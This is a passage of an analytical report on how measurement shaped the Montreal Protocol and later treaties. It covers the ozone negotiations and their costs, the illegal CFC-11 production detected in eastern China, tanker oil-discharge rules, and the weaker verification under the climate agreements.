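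"Undisputed" is also a little strong for the harm. The link between ultraviolet light and the common skin cancers was solid. These cancers occur on skin exposed to the sun, are more frequent in outdoor workers, and become more common towards the equator, where the ozone layer is naturally thinner. The EPA estimated from six studies that losing 1% of the ozone would raise their incidence by 4.8% to 7.6%. But its estimate of the resulting deaths among Americans alive at the time or born by 2075 ranged from 1.5 million to 4.5 million. The evidence on melanoma was less direct, and the crop forecasts relied on field trials of soybeans alone.

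Officials in Washington also disagreed. According to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan, Climate Hero* (2024), a collection of declassified documents, Interior Secretary Donald Hodel and his allies questioned the science, the health assessment and the economics. They particularly opposed a second stage of cuts, which would deepen the reduction from 20% to 50%. On 20 May, a White House discussion paper, the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), nevertheless described the costs of doing nothing as "potentially enormous".

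Five days earlier, the president's Council of Economic Advisers had estimated those costs in dollars. Moore (1987), in *Ozone Background Paper*, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths from skin cancer among Americans alive then or born by 2075. Moore valued this at about $1.3 trillion, roughly 100 times the cost of the measures, which was put at no more than $13 billion. Moore calculated these benefits from "current model projections" and did not need a measured ozone loss to do so.

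The memo gave weaker support to the additional 30% cut, which was the step the cabinet was fighting over. That cut would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion, and Moore thought it worthwhile, but its ratio of benefits to costs was much smaller. He added that governments would review the evidence before the cut took effect. Reagan approved both stages in late June. The National Security Archive credits the memo with helping to sway the administration, but notes that Secretary of State George Shultz intervened personally and that the record does not fully explain the president's decision.

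Better-known figures came later. In December 1987 the EPA estimated that meeting the treaty's 50% cut would cost the United States $27 billion up to 2075 if firms adopted the cheapest measures as soon as they could, and $38 billion if they were slow. Accounts of the treaty often pair the $27 billion with a benefit estimate of $6.4 trillion for the United States alone. However, EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), the agency's final study, valued the skin cancers avoided at between $1.4 trillion and $3.5 trillion, depending on how strict the controls were. Negotiators could not have relied on either EPA document in September 1987, but they did have earlier versions of the calculation, including an analysis that Claussen prepared for the Senate in May and described as preliminary (*Statement of Eileen Claussen*, 1987).

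The uncertainty in these numbers hardly affected the choice, because the lowest estimate of the benefit was still more than 35 times the highest estimate of the cost. A ratio this large also weakens the incentive to free-ride. Suppose a country's own cuts brought it only a tenth of the benefit it would get from worldwide cuts. With a ratio of 100 to 1, it would still gain ten dollars for each dollar it spent, whatever other countries did. For the United States, at least, cutting CFCs offered a far better return than the expensive poker chips did when the threshold was uncertain.

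### Did the ozone hole create the urgency?

A popular account mostly credits the discovery of the ozone hole for the agreement. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a policy brief from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, says that fear spread through the media and that the discovery spurred governments to move from the Vienna Convention to real limits on CFCs. The Option Space, a newsletter that examines whether a "warning shot" could bring about agreement on AI, also credits the hole with creating the urgency, but says it led to a treaty only because institutions and technical solutions were ready.

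The timing is consistent with the ozone hole having prompted the agreement, since states could not agree on limits in March 1985, learned of the hole in May and agreed on a 50% cut two years later. But during those two years CFC production was also growing quickly again, and the 1986 assessment gave governments a common scientific basis. Some of the pressure for limits also predated the hole's discovery. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) had opened negotiations in 1982, and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had sued in 1984 to make the EPA regulate CFCs. IISD's chronology is unreliable here, since it presents the American aerosol ban as a response to the hole, which was reported seven years after the ban began.

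Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, denied that the hole had shaped the talks. In *Ozone Diplomacy* he recalled that the delegates never discussed Antarctica and worked only from the global models. The EPA's decision to leave the hole out of its risk assessment makes his account easier to believe. Edward Parson's history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) also plays down the hole, and argues that the 1986 assessment mattered more because it settled scientific questions that the two sides had been able to dispute. The political scientist Peter Haas (1992) emphasised a network of atmospheric scientists and officials who shared an understanding of the problem and pressed it on their governments.

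Karen Litfin, another political scientist, argued instead in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that the hole influenced the negotiations even though it was officially excluded from discussion, because it made precaution seem reasonable to people who might otherwise have insisted on proof. Susan Solomon, the chemist who led the 1986 expedition to Antarctica, wrote in *Nature* in 2019 that the discovery had helped establish the treaty.

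These accounts can be reconciled. Benedick attended the negotiations and is a good witness to what delegates said, but a delegate who never mentioned Antarctica may still have read about the ozone hole in the newspaper. The documents from Washington show officials arguing over forecasts, costs and cancer deaths, and that argument decided the American position. The hole probably made it easier to win support for a strong treaty, though there is little sign that it determined the size of the cuts. If Litfin is right, a measurement did help bring about the signing, but it was an alarming observation that nobody could yet explain, and it fell short of a reliable measure of the threat.

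### Substitutes, lawsuits and trade

Industry could also imagine a future without CFCs, which helped states agree. DuPont, the largest producer, announced in September 1986 that it would support an international limit. The Option Space attributes this to profitable alternatives it had already developed, but the EPA's account complicates that explanation. The most promising replacement for CFC-12 in refrigerators and car air conditioners was HFC-134a, which contains no chlorine. In December 1987 it had passed only short-term toxicity tests and was still five or six years from the market. The EPA expected it to cost several times as much as CFC-12. The leading replacement for CFC-11 in foams was about as far off and would cost two to three times as much.

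Few customers would pay such prices while CFCs remained cheap and legal. A limit on CFCs would create the market for the substitutes, so regulation drove innovation at least as much as innovation drove regulation. Scarcity would also make the remaining CFCs more valuable, so a treaty was much less threatening to the producers than it might appear. The EPA calculated that by 2000 higher prices could transfer between $2.0 billion and $5.7 billion from American buyers, mainly to the chemical manufacturers. It worried that these profits might tempt the companies to delay the substitutes, and considered auctioning the quotas or charging a fee so the government would get the money instead.

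American law also gave American companies a reason to accept international limits. In 1977, Congress had authorised the EPA to regulate anything that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and so endanger health, without requiring the agency to prove that ozone was disappearing. A lawsuit against the EPA ended in a settlement that obliged it to propose regulations, or explain why it would not, by December 1987. The State Department warned that if the negotiations failed, the courts would probably force the agency to impose cuts on American companies alone. Companies that expected limits at home had good reason to want the same limits on their foreign competitors. Congress had in effect decided in 1977 that the country would not wait for measurements, and that decision also influenced its diplomacy.

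UNEP's *7th Revised Draft Protocol*, from July 1987, states in a footnote that the agency's executive director, Mostafa Tolba, inserted all the figures in the article on limits after informal talks in Brussels at the end of June. This gave governments specific numbers to argue about while they were still far apart. The United States had begun by seeking a 95% reduction, whereas the European Commission, Japan and the Soviet Union opposed going beyond 20%. The final 50% was a political compromise between these positions and was not based on a scientific threshold.

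The trade measures dealt with states that might prefer not to join. The original text, reproduced in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Bans on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, were to follow. A non-member was exempt from these bans only if it showed that it complied with the treaty's limits. The treaty would take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption, so early members did not risk making cuts while most of the market remained outside the treaty.

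Barrett and Dannenberg had these trade restrictions in mind, but such threats work best once a large bloc of members exists. They can better explain why later states joined than why the main producers agreed to form the bloc.

### What the states agreed to count

The Protocol set separate limits on the production and consumption of two groups of chemicals: five CFCs and three halons. Halons, used in fire extinguishers, contain bromine, which destroys ozone even more efficiently than the chlorine in CFCs. The treaty froze CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut them to 80% of those levels from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. It only froze halons, from 1992. Developing countries that used little of either could delay each step by ten years.

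The treaty defines a country's consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports

A country that makes 1,200 tonnes of CFC-11, imports 100 and exports 300 is counted as consuming 1,000 tonnes, whether or not anyone has used them yet. Because some chemicals destroy more ozone per tonne than others, UNEP's *Article 3* requires governments to multiply the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential and add up the results for each group. This potential is 1.0 for CFC-11, 0.8 for CFC-113 and between 3.0 and 10.0 for halons.

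Suppose that the same country also consumed 500 tonnes of CFC-113 in 1986. Its baseline is

(1,000 × 1.0) + (500 × 0.8) = 1,400 weighted tonnes

and a 50% cut leaves it with 700. It could use 700 tonnes of CFC-11 and give up CFC-113 altogether, or keep all its CFC-113, which counts as 400, and use 300 tonnes of CFC-11. This let each country start wherever cuts were cheapest. It could not make room for more CFCs by using fewer halons, because the two groups had separate limits.

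The formula also reinforced the trade measures. From 1993, exports to non-members no longer reduced a country's consumption figure. If the 300 tonnes in the example went to a non-member, the country's consumption of CFC-11 would count as 1,300 tonnes instead of 1,000, and it would have to cut domestic use to offset the difference.

The control variable depended partly on scientific judgement, since its weights came from atmospheric models and a note in the treaty described them as estimates that would need revision. But once governments had agreed on the weights, they needed only arithmetic and honest records to calculate a country's consumption.

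States agreed to these cuts before they had complete records of production and trade. In December 1987 the EPA was still ordering American companies to report how much they had made, imported and exported in 1986, the baseline year. The existing statistics lumped companies together and left out most of the controlled chemicals. The treaty allowed governments to submit "the best possible estimates" where they had no data, and it left the procedure for dealing with violations to a later meeting. But the EPA believed that only seven American firms produced the chemicals and that fewer than 20 imported or exported them. Governments could see when they signed that these quantities would be easy to measure.

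### From halving to phasing out

While diplomats met in Montreal, research aircraft flew from Chile into that year's ozone hole. One of the flights that supplied the clearest evidence was on 16 September, the day of the signing. As the plane entered the hole, chlorine monoxide rose sharply and ozone fell. Scientists announced the first results two weeks later.

The Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported on 15 March 1988, the day after the US Senate approved the treaty. It concluded that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole. It also found that ozone had declined by 1.7% to 3.0% since 1969 between 30 and 64 degrees north, where most Americans and Europeans live, after allowing for natural variation.

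DuPont's reaction is some of the best evidence that measuring ozone changed a decision. In early March the company's chairman told three senators that the science did not justify drastic cuts. On 24 March, nine days after the panel's report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. Its commercial position had not changed in those three weeks, although years of work on substitutes made the decision easier.

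The new evidence also showed why halving CFCs would not be enough. The stock of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was growing by 5% a year while about 2% of it broke down each year, so emissions equalled about 7% of the stock. Halving emissions to 3.5% of the stock would still have let it grow by 1.5% a year at first, and it would eventually have levelled off about 75% higher than in 1987. Just to stop the growth, the world had to cut emissions by about 71%.

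That was tolerable while governments believed the damage lay far in the future. Once they knew that the chlorine already in the air was opening a hole every spring, a rule that permitted much more of it made little sense. Litfin describes how the discussion moved from uncertain forecasts of ozone loss to the amount of chlorine, which scientists could measure and project with much more confidence. Observations of ozone and chlorine together gave governments an environmental goal, returning chlorine to its level before the hole appeared, and simple arithmetic then pointed to a complete phase-out.

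The Montreal Protocol was designed to be tightened as new evidence arrived. It required expert reviews from 1990 onwards, and allowed a two-thirds majority representing at least half of the members' consumption to tighten the limits on listed chemicals for everyone. In London in 1990, members brought the 50% cut forward from mid-1998 to January 1995, as the text in the Marine Mammal Commission's treaty compendium shows, and agreed to end CFC production by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the end date to 1996. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes that the Copenhagen adjustments bound every party from September 1993, so no state could keep the old limits by declining to ratify the new ones. Adding chemicals to the list was harder because it required amendments, which bound only the states that ratified them, as with the Kigali Amendment of 2016 on HFCs.

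Measurement explains only part of this tightening. Substitutes were arriving sooner than the EPA had expected, and the London meeting created the Multilateral Fund to pay developing countries' costs, which helped bring in China and India. The 1987 text had promised financial help only in general terms. Still, the link between chlorine and the observed ozone loss, rather than cheaper substitutes or the fund, explains why governments decided that a cut of half was too little.

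Measurements of rising CFC concentrations and of ultraviolet light's effect on skin mattered most to the signing in September 1987, along with the prospect of counting production at a small number of factories. The measured loss of ozone and the proof of its cause mattered more when states later strengthened the agreement. Governments that insisted on confirmation of a global loss would have had to wait only six more months, but they could not have known that at the signing, when models still forecast a loss too small to detect for decades.

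## What does monitoring add once a treaty is in force?

According to government reports under the Montreal Protocol, world production of CFC-11 had been close to zero since 2006. A global ban took full effect in 2010, but air samples later showed that somebody was probably making it again.

### A gas that declined too slowly

CFC-11 emissions continue for decades after production ends because old insulating foam and cooling equipment still hold large amounts of the gas, which slowly leaks out. Scientists call this stored gas the *bank*. As the bank emptied, emissions should have fallen and the concentration of CFC-11 in the air should have declined faster. Projections made after 2002 showed the rate of decline increasing by a factor of 1.5 to 2.

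Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed. In air from 12 remote sites around the world, the concentration fell by a steady 0.85% a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

A year's emissions equal the change in the atmospheric stock plus the amount that broke down, so these percentages are enough to work out how emissions changed. Montzka and colleagues used a lifetime of 57.5 years in their main calculation, which means that 1/57.5 of the stock, or 1.74%, breaks down each year. The table applies this rate to every 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 in the air. The second row uses the average decline of 0.5% a year for 2014–2018 from a follow-up study, *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton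 and colleagues, 2021).

| Period | Tonnes that broke down each year | Tonnes by which the stock fell | Tonnes emitted to make up the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2012 | 17.4 | 8.5 | 8.9 |
| 2014–2018 | 17.4 | 5.0 | 12.4 |

Emissions per 1,000 tonnes of stock rose by 39%, but the stock shrank by roughly 6%, so total emissions rose by about 30%. The 2018 paper used a fuller model that tracks the gas between the hemispheres and up into the stratosphere. It estimated emissions of 54,000 tonnes a year for 2002–2012 and 67,000 for 2014–2016, an increase of 25%, give or take 13 percentage points.

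The lifetime is uncertain, with plausible values from 43 to 67 years. A wrong lifetime makes the emissions estimate for every year too high or too low, but it hardly affects the change from one period to the next, which is what exposed the producers. Montzka gave the Associated Press (2018) a rounder figure of 2% breaking down each year. Using it would raise the two results in the table to 11.5 and 15.0 tonnes, but the difference between them would still be 3.5 tonnes.

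A real slowdown in the breakdown of CFC-11 would be more of a problem, because it would look just like new emissions. Sunlight destroys the gas only after air currents have carried it into the stratosphere, and these currents vary. Simulations suggested that this variation could account for as much as half of the apparent increase in emissions in 2014–2016. But it could not easily explain why the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by 50%. Most CFC-11 comes from the north and takes about a year to mix into the south, so a larger difference suggests new emissions in the north. No simulation with constant emissions reproduced the growth.

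Old foam was not a convincing explanation either. If the production reports were accurate, the share of the bank that leaked each year would have had to double in about 15 years. Demolishing old buildings might release more of the gas, but that increase should have appeared first in rich countries, and American emissions were falling. Montzka and colleagues concluded that the most likely source was unreported new production.

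Scientists did not need any government's cooperation to reach this conclusion. They needed clean air, good instruments and the gas's approximate lifetime, none of which a false production report could affect. But the method detects only large violations. Measurement error alone made estimates of a single year's global emissions uncertain by 1,500 to 3,000 tonnes, so a factory secretly making a few hundred tonnes would have escaped notice.

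### From a global total to two provinces

Measurements at the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii gave the first clue to where the CFC-11 was coming from. Since at least 2009, the levels of two other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large quantities had risen and fallen together at the observatory every autumn. After 2012, CFC-11 began to rise and fall with them, which suggested that it was also coming from eastern Asia.

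Hawaii is too far from the source for measurements there to reveal much more. Matthew Rigby, an atmospheric scientist at the University of Bristol, told Eos, "The further you get from the source, the more diffuse the signal becomes." In 2019, Rigby and colleagues used data from two closer stations, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. They traced the path of each polluted plume using wind records, then calculated which pattern of emissions would best explain all the plumes together. They found that eastern China had been emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more since 2013, mainly in or around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

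These are the revised estimates in NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021), in thousands of tonnes a year.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| High years (from 2014 to 2017 or 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The changes in global emissions between periods are known more precisely than the emissions in each period. Most of the wide margin on each period's estimate comes from uncertainty about the gas's lifetime, which affects all three periods alike. Global emissions rose by 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes a year and then fell by 17,000 ± 7,000 tonnes a year.

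Eastern China accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. Nobody has identified where the rest came from, because no station was close enough to the source.

The treaty bans making new CFC-11, even if all of it stays sealed in foam, but it doesn't ban leaks from old refrigerators. Emissions of CFC-11 alone therefore can't show whether a country is complying. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, helped to address this problem by looking for traces of manufacturing. Factories make CFC-11 from carbon tetrachloride and usually produce some CFC-12 along with it. Emissions of carbon tetrachloride and CFC-12 from eastern China had followed a similar pattern to those of CFC-11, which pointed to new production there.

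Air samples could identify a country and two provinces, but not a company. The country matters to the other parties because the treaty obligation belongs to the state, but a government that wants to stop the production needs to know exactly where it is happening. Investigators on the ground came closer to finding that out, and Inside Climate News' *A New Study Closes the Case on the Mysterious Rise* credits them, together with the scientific studies, with prompting a crackdown by the Chinese authorities.

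### After the alarm

China inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and announced tougher enforcement. The inspectors found far less illegal production than the air samples implied, but emissions still fell. In a 2021 paper, Montzka and colleagues estimated that global emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019. By early 2020 the concentration was falling by 1.0% a year, the fastest decline since regular measurements began in the 1970s. The change came too early for the pandemic to explain it.

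Exposure probably helped cause the decline, but some of it may have begun before the 2018 paper came out in May of that year. Park and colleagues infer that production in eastern China fell during 2017 and 2018. Eastern China also accounted for only about 60% of the global decline, plus or minus 30 percentage points, so emissions probably fell elsewhere too, including in places that no one had publicly accused.

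CFC-11 emissions rose from 2013, but scientists did not publish the finding until five years later. In the meantime, manufacturers had probably put most of the new CFC-11 into insulating foam, where air sampling could not detect it. Montzka and colleagues estimate unreported production at 25,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018, and think it had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes by 2020 to the bank of CFC-11 still held in products. The upper end of that range is about half of the bank that already existed.

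The treaty could tolerate the delay because the danger develops slowly. If production does not resume, the episode will add at most 60 parts per trillion of chlorine to the atmosphere, less than 2.5% of the total from other long-lived gases. If production had continued and kept emissions at their 2002–2016 average, the episode would have added about 300 parts per trillion by 2100. Monitoring would have to be much faster for a threat that could cause its harm within months.

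### A rule that inspectors could see

A treaty on oil pollution shows what can happen when states begin by limiting something that is hard to observe. On an average voyage, about 300 tons of crude oil stay on the walls of a tanker's tanks after it unloads. Crews used to wash the tanks or fill them with seawater as ballast, then pump the oily mixture into the ocean. By the 1970s, tankers were releasing an estimated one million tons of oil a year this way.

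*Regime design matters* (Mitchell 1994, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg 2007) compares two rules against discharging oil from tankers at sea. From 1978, the first rule limited a tanker's discharge on each voyage to one fifteen-thousandth of its cargo capacity. For a ship carrying 150,000 tons of oil, the limit was 10 tons, compared with the roughly 450 tons it would have released without any controls.

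Oil companies' own surveys from 1972 to 1977 show how far the fleet was from this standard. The companies' tankers discharged about three times the future limit. Tankers run by independent owners, which made up two thirds of the fleet, discharged about thirty times the limit. The surveys stopped before the limit took effect, so they do not measure compliance directly. The best later figures are assumptions. The US National Academy of Sciences assumed in 1981 that half of all tankers were breaking the limit, and in 1989 that 15% to 20% were. Nobody could count the violations properly, which also made them hard to punish.

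The second rule required tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep seawater away from the oil, or equipment for washing the tanks with crude oil during unloading, or both. Mitchell checked the register of large tankers for 1991.

| Year the tanker was built | Required equipment | Tankers that had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 or earlier | Either one | 94% |
| 1980–1982 | Separate ballast tanks | 98% |
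| After 1982 | Both | 98% |

This is surprising, because the equipment cost more than limiting discharges would have, and the rule requiring it was more controversial. Governments had adopted the discharge limits unanimously, while France, Japan and several shipping nations had opposed the ballast tanks. Washing with crude oil saved operators money, so the treaty was only part of the reason they did it. The ballast tanks are better evidence of the treaty's effect, since they added nearly 5% to the price of a new ship, took up cargo space and earned the owner nothing.

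Mitchell attributes the difference mainly to how easily others could see a violation and respond to it. A tanker that makes ten trips a year for thirty years has 300 opportunities to dump oil, usually far from any witness. It can be built without the right tanks only once, and the shipyard, insurer and certifier would all know. Inspectors can also check for the tanks when the ship is in port, whereas a patrol that finds an oil slick may not be able to tell which ship left it. Proposals to verify AI chips, instead of what people do with them, follow similar reasoning.

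Penalties were also weaker for illegal discharges than for missing equipment. For discharges on the high seas, the country where the tanker was registered had to prosecute, and it risked losing registration fees if it was strict. Even in coastal waters, fewer than a third of detected violators paid a fine. The average fine never exceeded $7,000, so a captain could expect to lose less than about $2,300 even if someone spotted the discharge. By contrast, a ship without the required equipment might be unable to get insurance, and any port could detain it, costing the owner several thousand dollars a day.

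Because the second rule improved both visibility and penalties, the comparison cannot show how much each contributed. The history of the discharge limit suggests that visibility alone was not enough. Tankers dumped their oil on the way back to collect more, so a ship that arrived at the loading port with clean tanks had almost certainly broken the limit. An inspector could have seen this at once and known which ship was responsible. But the loading ports belonged to oil-exporting countries, which had little interest in marine pollution and feared losing business to ports that did not inspect. One industry expert told Mitchell that there was no record of any prosecution under this limit.

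The equipment rule moved inspections to ports in oil-importing countries, where voters cared about dirty beaches. In 1982, fourteen European maritime authorities agreed to inspect a quarter of the ships that called at their ports. All fourteen checked pollution certificates, even though several of their governments had voted against requiring the ballast tanks. Reports to the International Maritime Organization show that the share of certificates that were missing or inaccurate fell from 9% in 1984 to 1% in 1990.

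A useful check needs an observer independent of the party being inspected, and results that arrive before the harm is done. It must also identify who is responsible and reach an authority willing and able to act. The ozone treaty had no equivalent of a port that could detain a ship. Its members could draw attention to the CFC-11 and ask for explanations, but only China could close a factory in Shandong. The outcome might have been different if the Chinese government had wanted production to continue.

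### Where nobody samples the air

A known discrepancy can last for years, as it has with another gas, HFC-23. This powerful greenhouse gas is mostly a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, and the Kigali Amendment requires countries to report and reduce their emissions of it. *Expanding the Watch* (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, 2026) reports that known sources and reported reductions imply global emissions of between 1,600 and 3,700 tonnes in 2023. Atmospheric measurements put the actual figure at around 14,200 tonnes, and known sources cannot explain the gap.

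Scientists can detect such gases in the global average but may have no station near enough to trace their source. Doniger, Fralick and Kaur, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, wrote in June 2025 that data from Gosan suggested that eastern China might account for up to half of the HFC-23 gap. They also cited a 2020 list of regions that largely lacked monitoring coverage, including all of South America, most of Africa, eastern Europe, and western, central and southern Asia. A producer would be more likely to avoid detection by moving to one of these regions.

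The treaty's members have worked slowly to fill gaps in monitoring since the CFC-11 affair, and eight years after the CFC-11 paper, most of this work consisted of studies, evaluations and pilots. In 2021 the members asked for a study of the gaps and the cost of filling them, and in 2023 for a map of possible sites. In 2024 they set aside $400,000 to evaluate sites. In May 2025 the committee that runs the Multilateral Fund agreed to consider paying for three pilot projects, and the members took the plans further at their annual meeting later that year. The World Meteorological Organization may run the projects, but its role was still under discussion in June 2026.

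The existing network also depends heavily on a few governments. NOAA runs one of the two global systems that detected the extra CFC-11, and NASA supports the other. In 2025 the US administration proposed deep cuts to earth science at both agencies, although Doniger and colleagues noted that Congress had rejected similar cuts before. A separate network measures the ozone layer itself, using more than 50 Dobson and 85 Brewer instruments in 55 countries. These instruments are ageing, and they need regular calibration because ozone recovers so slowly that a small error could hide the trend. Dulguerov and colleagues warn that the closure of a calibration centre in Japan puts monitoring in its region at significant risk.

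## Why has a well-measured climate not produced an equally strong treaty?

The Mauna Loa Observatory, which gave the first clue to where the illegal CFC-11 was coming from, also has the longest continuous record of carbon dioxide (CO2) in the air. The record began with a reading of 313 parts per million (ppm) on 29 March 1958, according to UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million*. In May 2026 the Scripps Institution of Oceanography measured an average of 432.0 ppm at the observatory, and NOAA, which keeps a separate record there, measured 432.3 ppm. The measurements are generally accurate to within 0.2 ppm, according to *How we measure background CO2 levels on Mauna Loa* (Tans and Thoning, 2008), so the rise since 1958 is hundreds of times larger than the error.

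Other steps between activity and harm are less certain. The emissions figure below comes from Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an article on the UN Environment Programme's latest Emissions Gap Report. The figure includes every greenhouse gas, measured in *CO2 equivalent*, the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. The other two figures come from Ko Barrett's *Record greenhouse gases trap in more heat for the future* (2026) and WMO's *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026).

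| Link | Latest figure | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Activity: emissions in 2025 | 58.4 billion tonnes | ± 5.5 billion tonnes |
| Accumulated pressure: average CO2 in 2025 | 426.8 ppm | Well under 1 ppm |
| State of the system: temperature in 2025, compared with 1850–1900 | 1.43 °C warmer | ± 0.13 °C |
| Harm: income lost per degree of warming | No agreed figure | Estimates differ about sixfold |

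Scientists also know the cause. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, 2026) attributes 1.37 °C of warming to human activity and estimates that this warming is increasing by 0.27 °C per decade (range 0.2 to 0.4 °C).

Governments calculate their emissions in *inventories*, mostly by multiplying the amount of an activity by an emission factor, the emissions per unit of that activity. Burning 1,000 tonnes of coal that is 70% carbon releases about 2,570 tonnes of CO2, because each carbon atom combines with two heavier oxygen atoms. The method works well for fossil fuels because companies weigh, sell and pay tax on them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, puts the uncertainty in global fossil CO2 emissions at about 8%, compared with 30% for methane and 70% for CO2 from land use.

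Some of the disagreement about land comes from differing definitions. Many governments count all the carbon their managed forests absorb, including growth that would have happened anyway because there is more CO2 in the air. Global models do not credit that growth to human management. *Critical adjustment of land mitigation pathways for assessing countries' climate progress* (Grassi et al., 2021) found that the two methods differed by about 5.5 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, roughly the emissions of the United States.

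Satellites can now trace large methane leaks to individual wells, pipelines and landfills. UNEP alerts the governments and companies concerned, but in October 2025 it reported that they had responded to only 12% of these alerts, up from 1% a year earlier.

### Can anyone see a climate treaty in the data?

*Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide Growth Rate* (Rasmussen, 2025) found no effect of climate agreements in the Mauna Loa record. CO2 was rising by slightly less than 1 ppm a year in the 1960s and by 2.68 ± 0.28 ppm a year in mid-2025.

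This is a fair test of whether the problem is getting worse, but it can't easily show whether a treaty had any effect. About half of the CO2 people emit stays in the air, and land and oceans absorb the rest. If that share stays constant, a 5% cut in world emissions would slow the annual rise by about 0.13 ppm, less than half of Rasmussen's margin of error. Natural variation is larger still. CO2 rose by 3.5 ppm between 2023 and 2024 but by only 2.8 ppm the following year, as Xinhua's *Greenhouse gas levels reach record high in 2025* (2026) reports. Emissions had hardly changed, and the difference came mostly from forests and soils, which absorbed more carbon as they recovered from the drought and fires of a strong El Niño.

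Atmospheric measurements show the world's total emissions very well but show little about any one country's policy. States rely on emissions inventories for that, and what they have promised to do with those inventories has changed a good deal since 1992.

### From binding limits to pledges

| Agreement | Collective aim | What each state must do | Consequence of falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN climate convention, 1992 | Avoid "dangerous" greenhouse gas levels, with no figure | Report emissions | None |
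| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Developed countries cut at least 5% from 1990 levels by 2008–2012 | Developed countries: meet a national limit | Make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period |
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Stay below 2 °C | Nothing binding: states list voluntary pledges | None |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Stay well below 2 °C and pursue 1.5 °C | Submit a pledge every five years and report on progress | Review by a "non-punitive" committee |

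Only Kyoto set binding limits on national emissions. In July 1997, five months before the negotiators finished, the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The United States signed Kyoto but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, let its emissions rise far above its limit, and announced in 2011 that it was leaving. The 30% penalty for exceeding a limit never applied to Canada, because it would have been deducted from Canada's allowance for a period after it had left.

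The Kyoto Protocol shows that countries can comply with a treaty that still does little about climate change. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that all 36 full participants met their obligations, nine of them with the help of credits bought abroad. But many former communist countries had limits well above what they were emitting after their economies collapsed, and the treaty put no limits on China or India.

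In a reversal of the earlier bargain, nearly every state joined the Paris Agreement, and each chose its own target. The agreement obliges a state to prepare a pledge that it "intends to achieve" and to take measures at home, but it deliberately does not oblige the state to reach the promised level. On the last day of the conference, the American delegation found a sentence saying that developed countries "shall" adopt absolute, economy-wide targets. It insisted on "should", because a binding target would probably have required the Senate's consent. In a 2025 advisory opinion, which is not itself binding, the International Court of Justice said that states have less freedom than this suggests, since their pledges must reflect their highest possible ambition.

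The reporting rules are firmer. Most countries must submit an inventory at least every two years, and experts review it. In the terms used for the ozone treaty, the Paris Agreement has a threat variable (global temperature) and good monitoring, but it does not limit a control variable for any particular country.

Countries' pledges fall well short of the temperature goals. Carbon Brief reports that if governments carry them out in full, emissions in 2035 will be 11% to 15% below their 2025 level. According to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a repost of UNEP's summary, staying below 2 °C requires a 24% cut by 2035, and returning to 1.5 °C by 2100 after the smallest overshoot still possible requires 45%. Even with the more ambitious pledges that depend on outside help, emissions in 2035 would exceed the levels needed for these goals by 6 billion and 16 billion tonnes a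 year, respectively. Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026) cites UNEP's projections of 2.6 °C of warming this century if countries keep their pledges and 2.8 °C under current policies.

Keeping a pledge does not necessarily mean much either. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist, points out that countries on track to meet their targets have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce anyway.

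On 27 January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time, a year after giving notice, and faced no penalty. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* had estimated that the withdrawal would cancel about 0.1 °C of the improvement in projected warming. President Trump has also ordered a withdrawal from the 1992 convention.

### Costs, benefits and who receives them

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) asked why the United States led the ozone negotiations but refused to join Kyoto. He compared what each protocol offered the country, using the EPA's 1988 figures for Montreal and estimates by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto.

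| What happens | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| All parties carry out Montreal | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |
| The United States carries out Montreal alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion |
| All parties carry out Kyoto | $12 billion | $325 billion |
| The United States carries out Kyoto alone | About zero | $325 billion |

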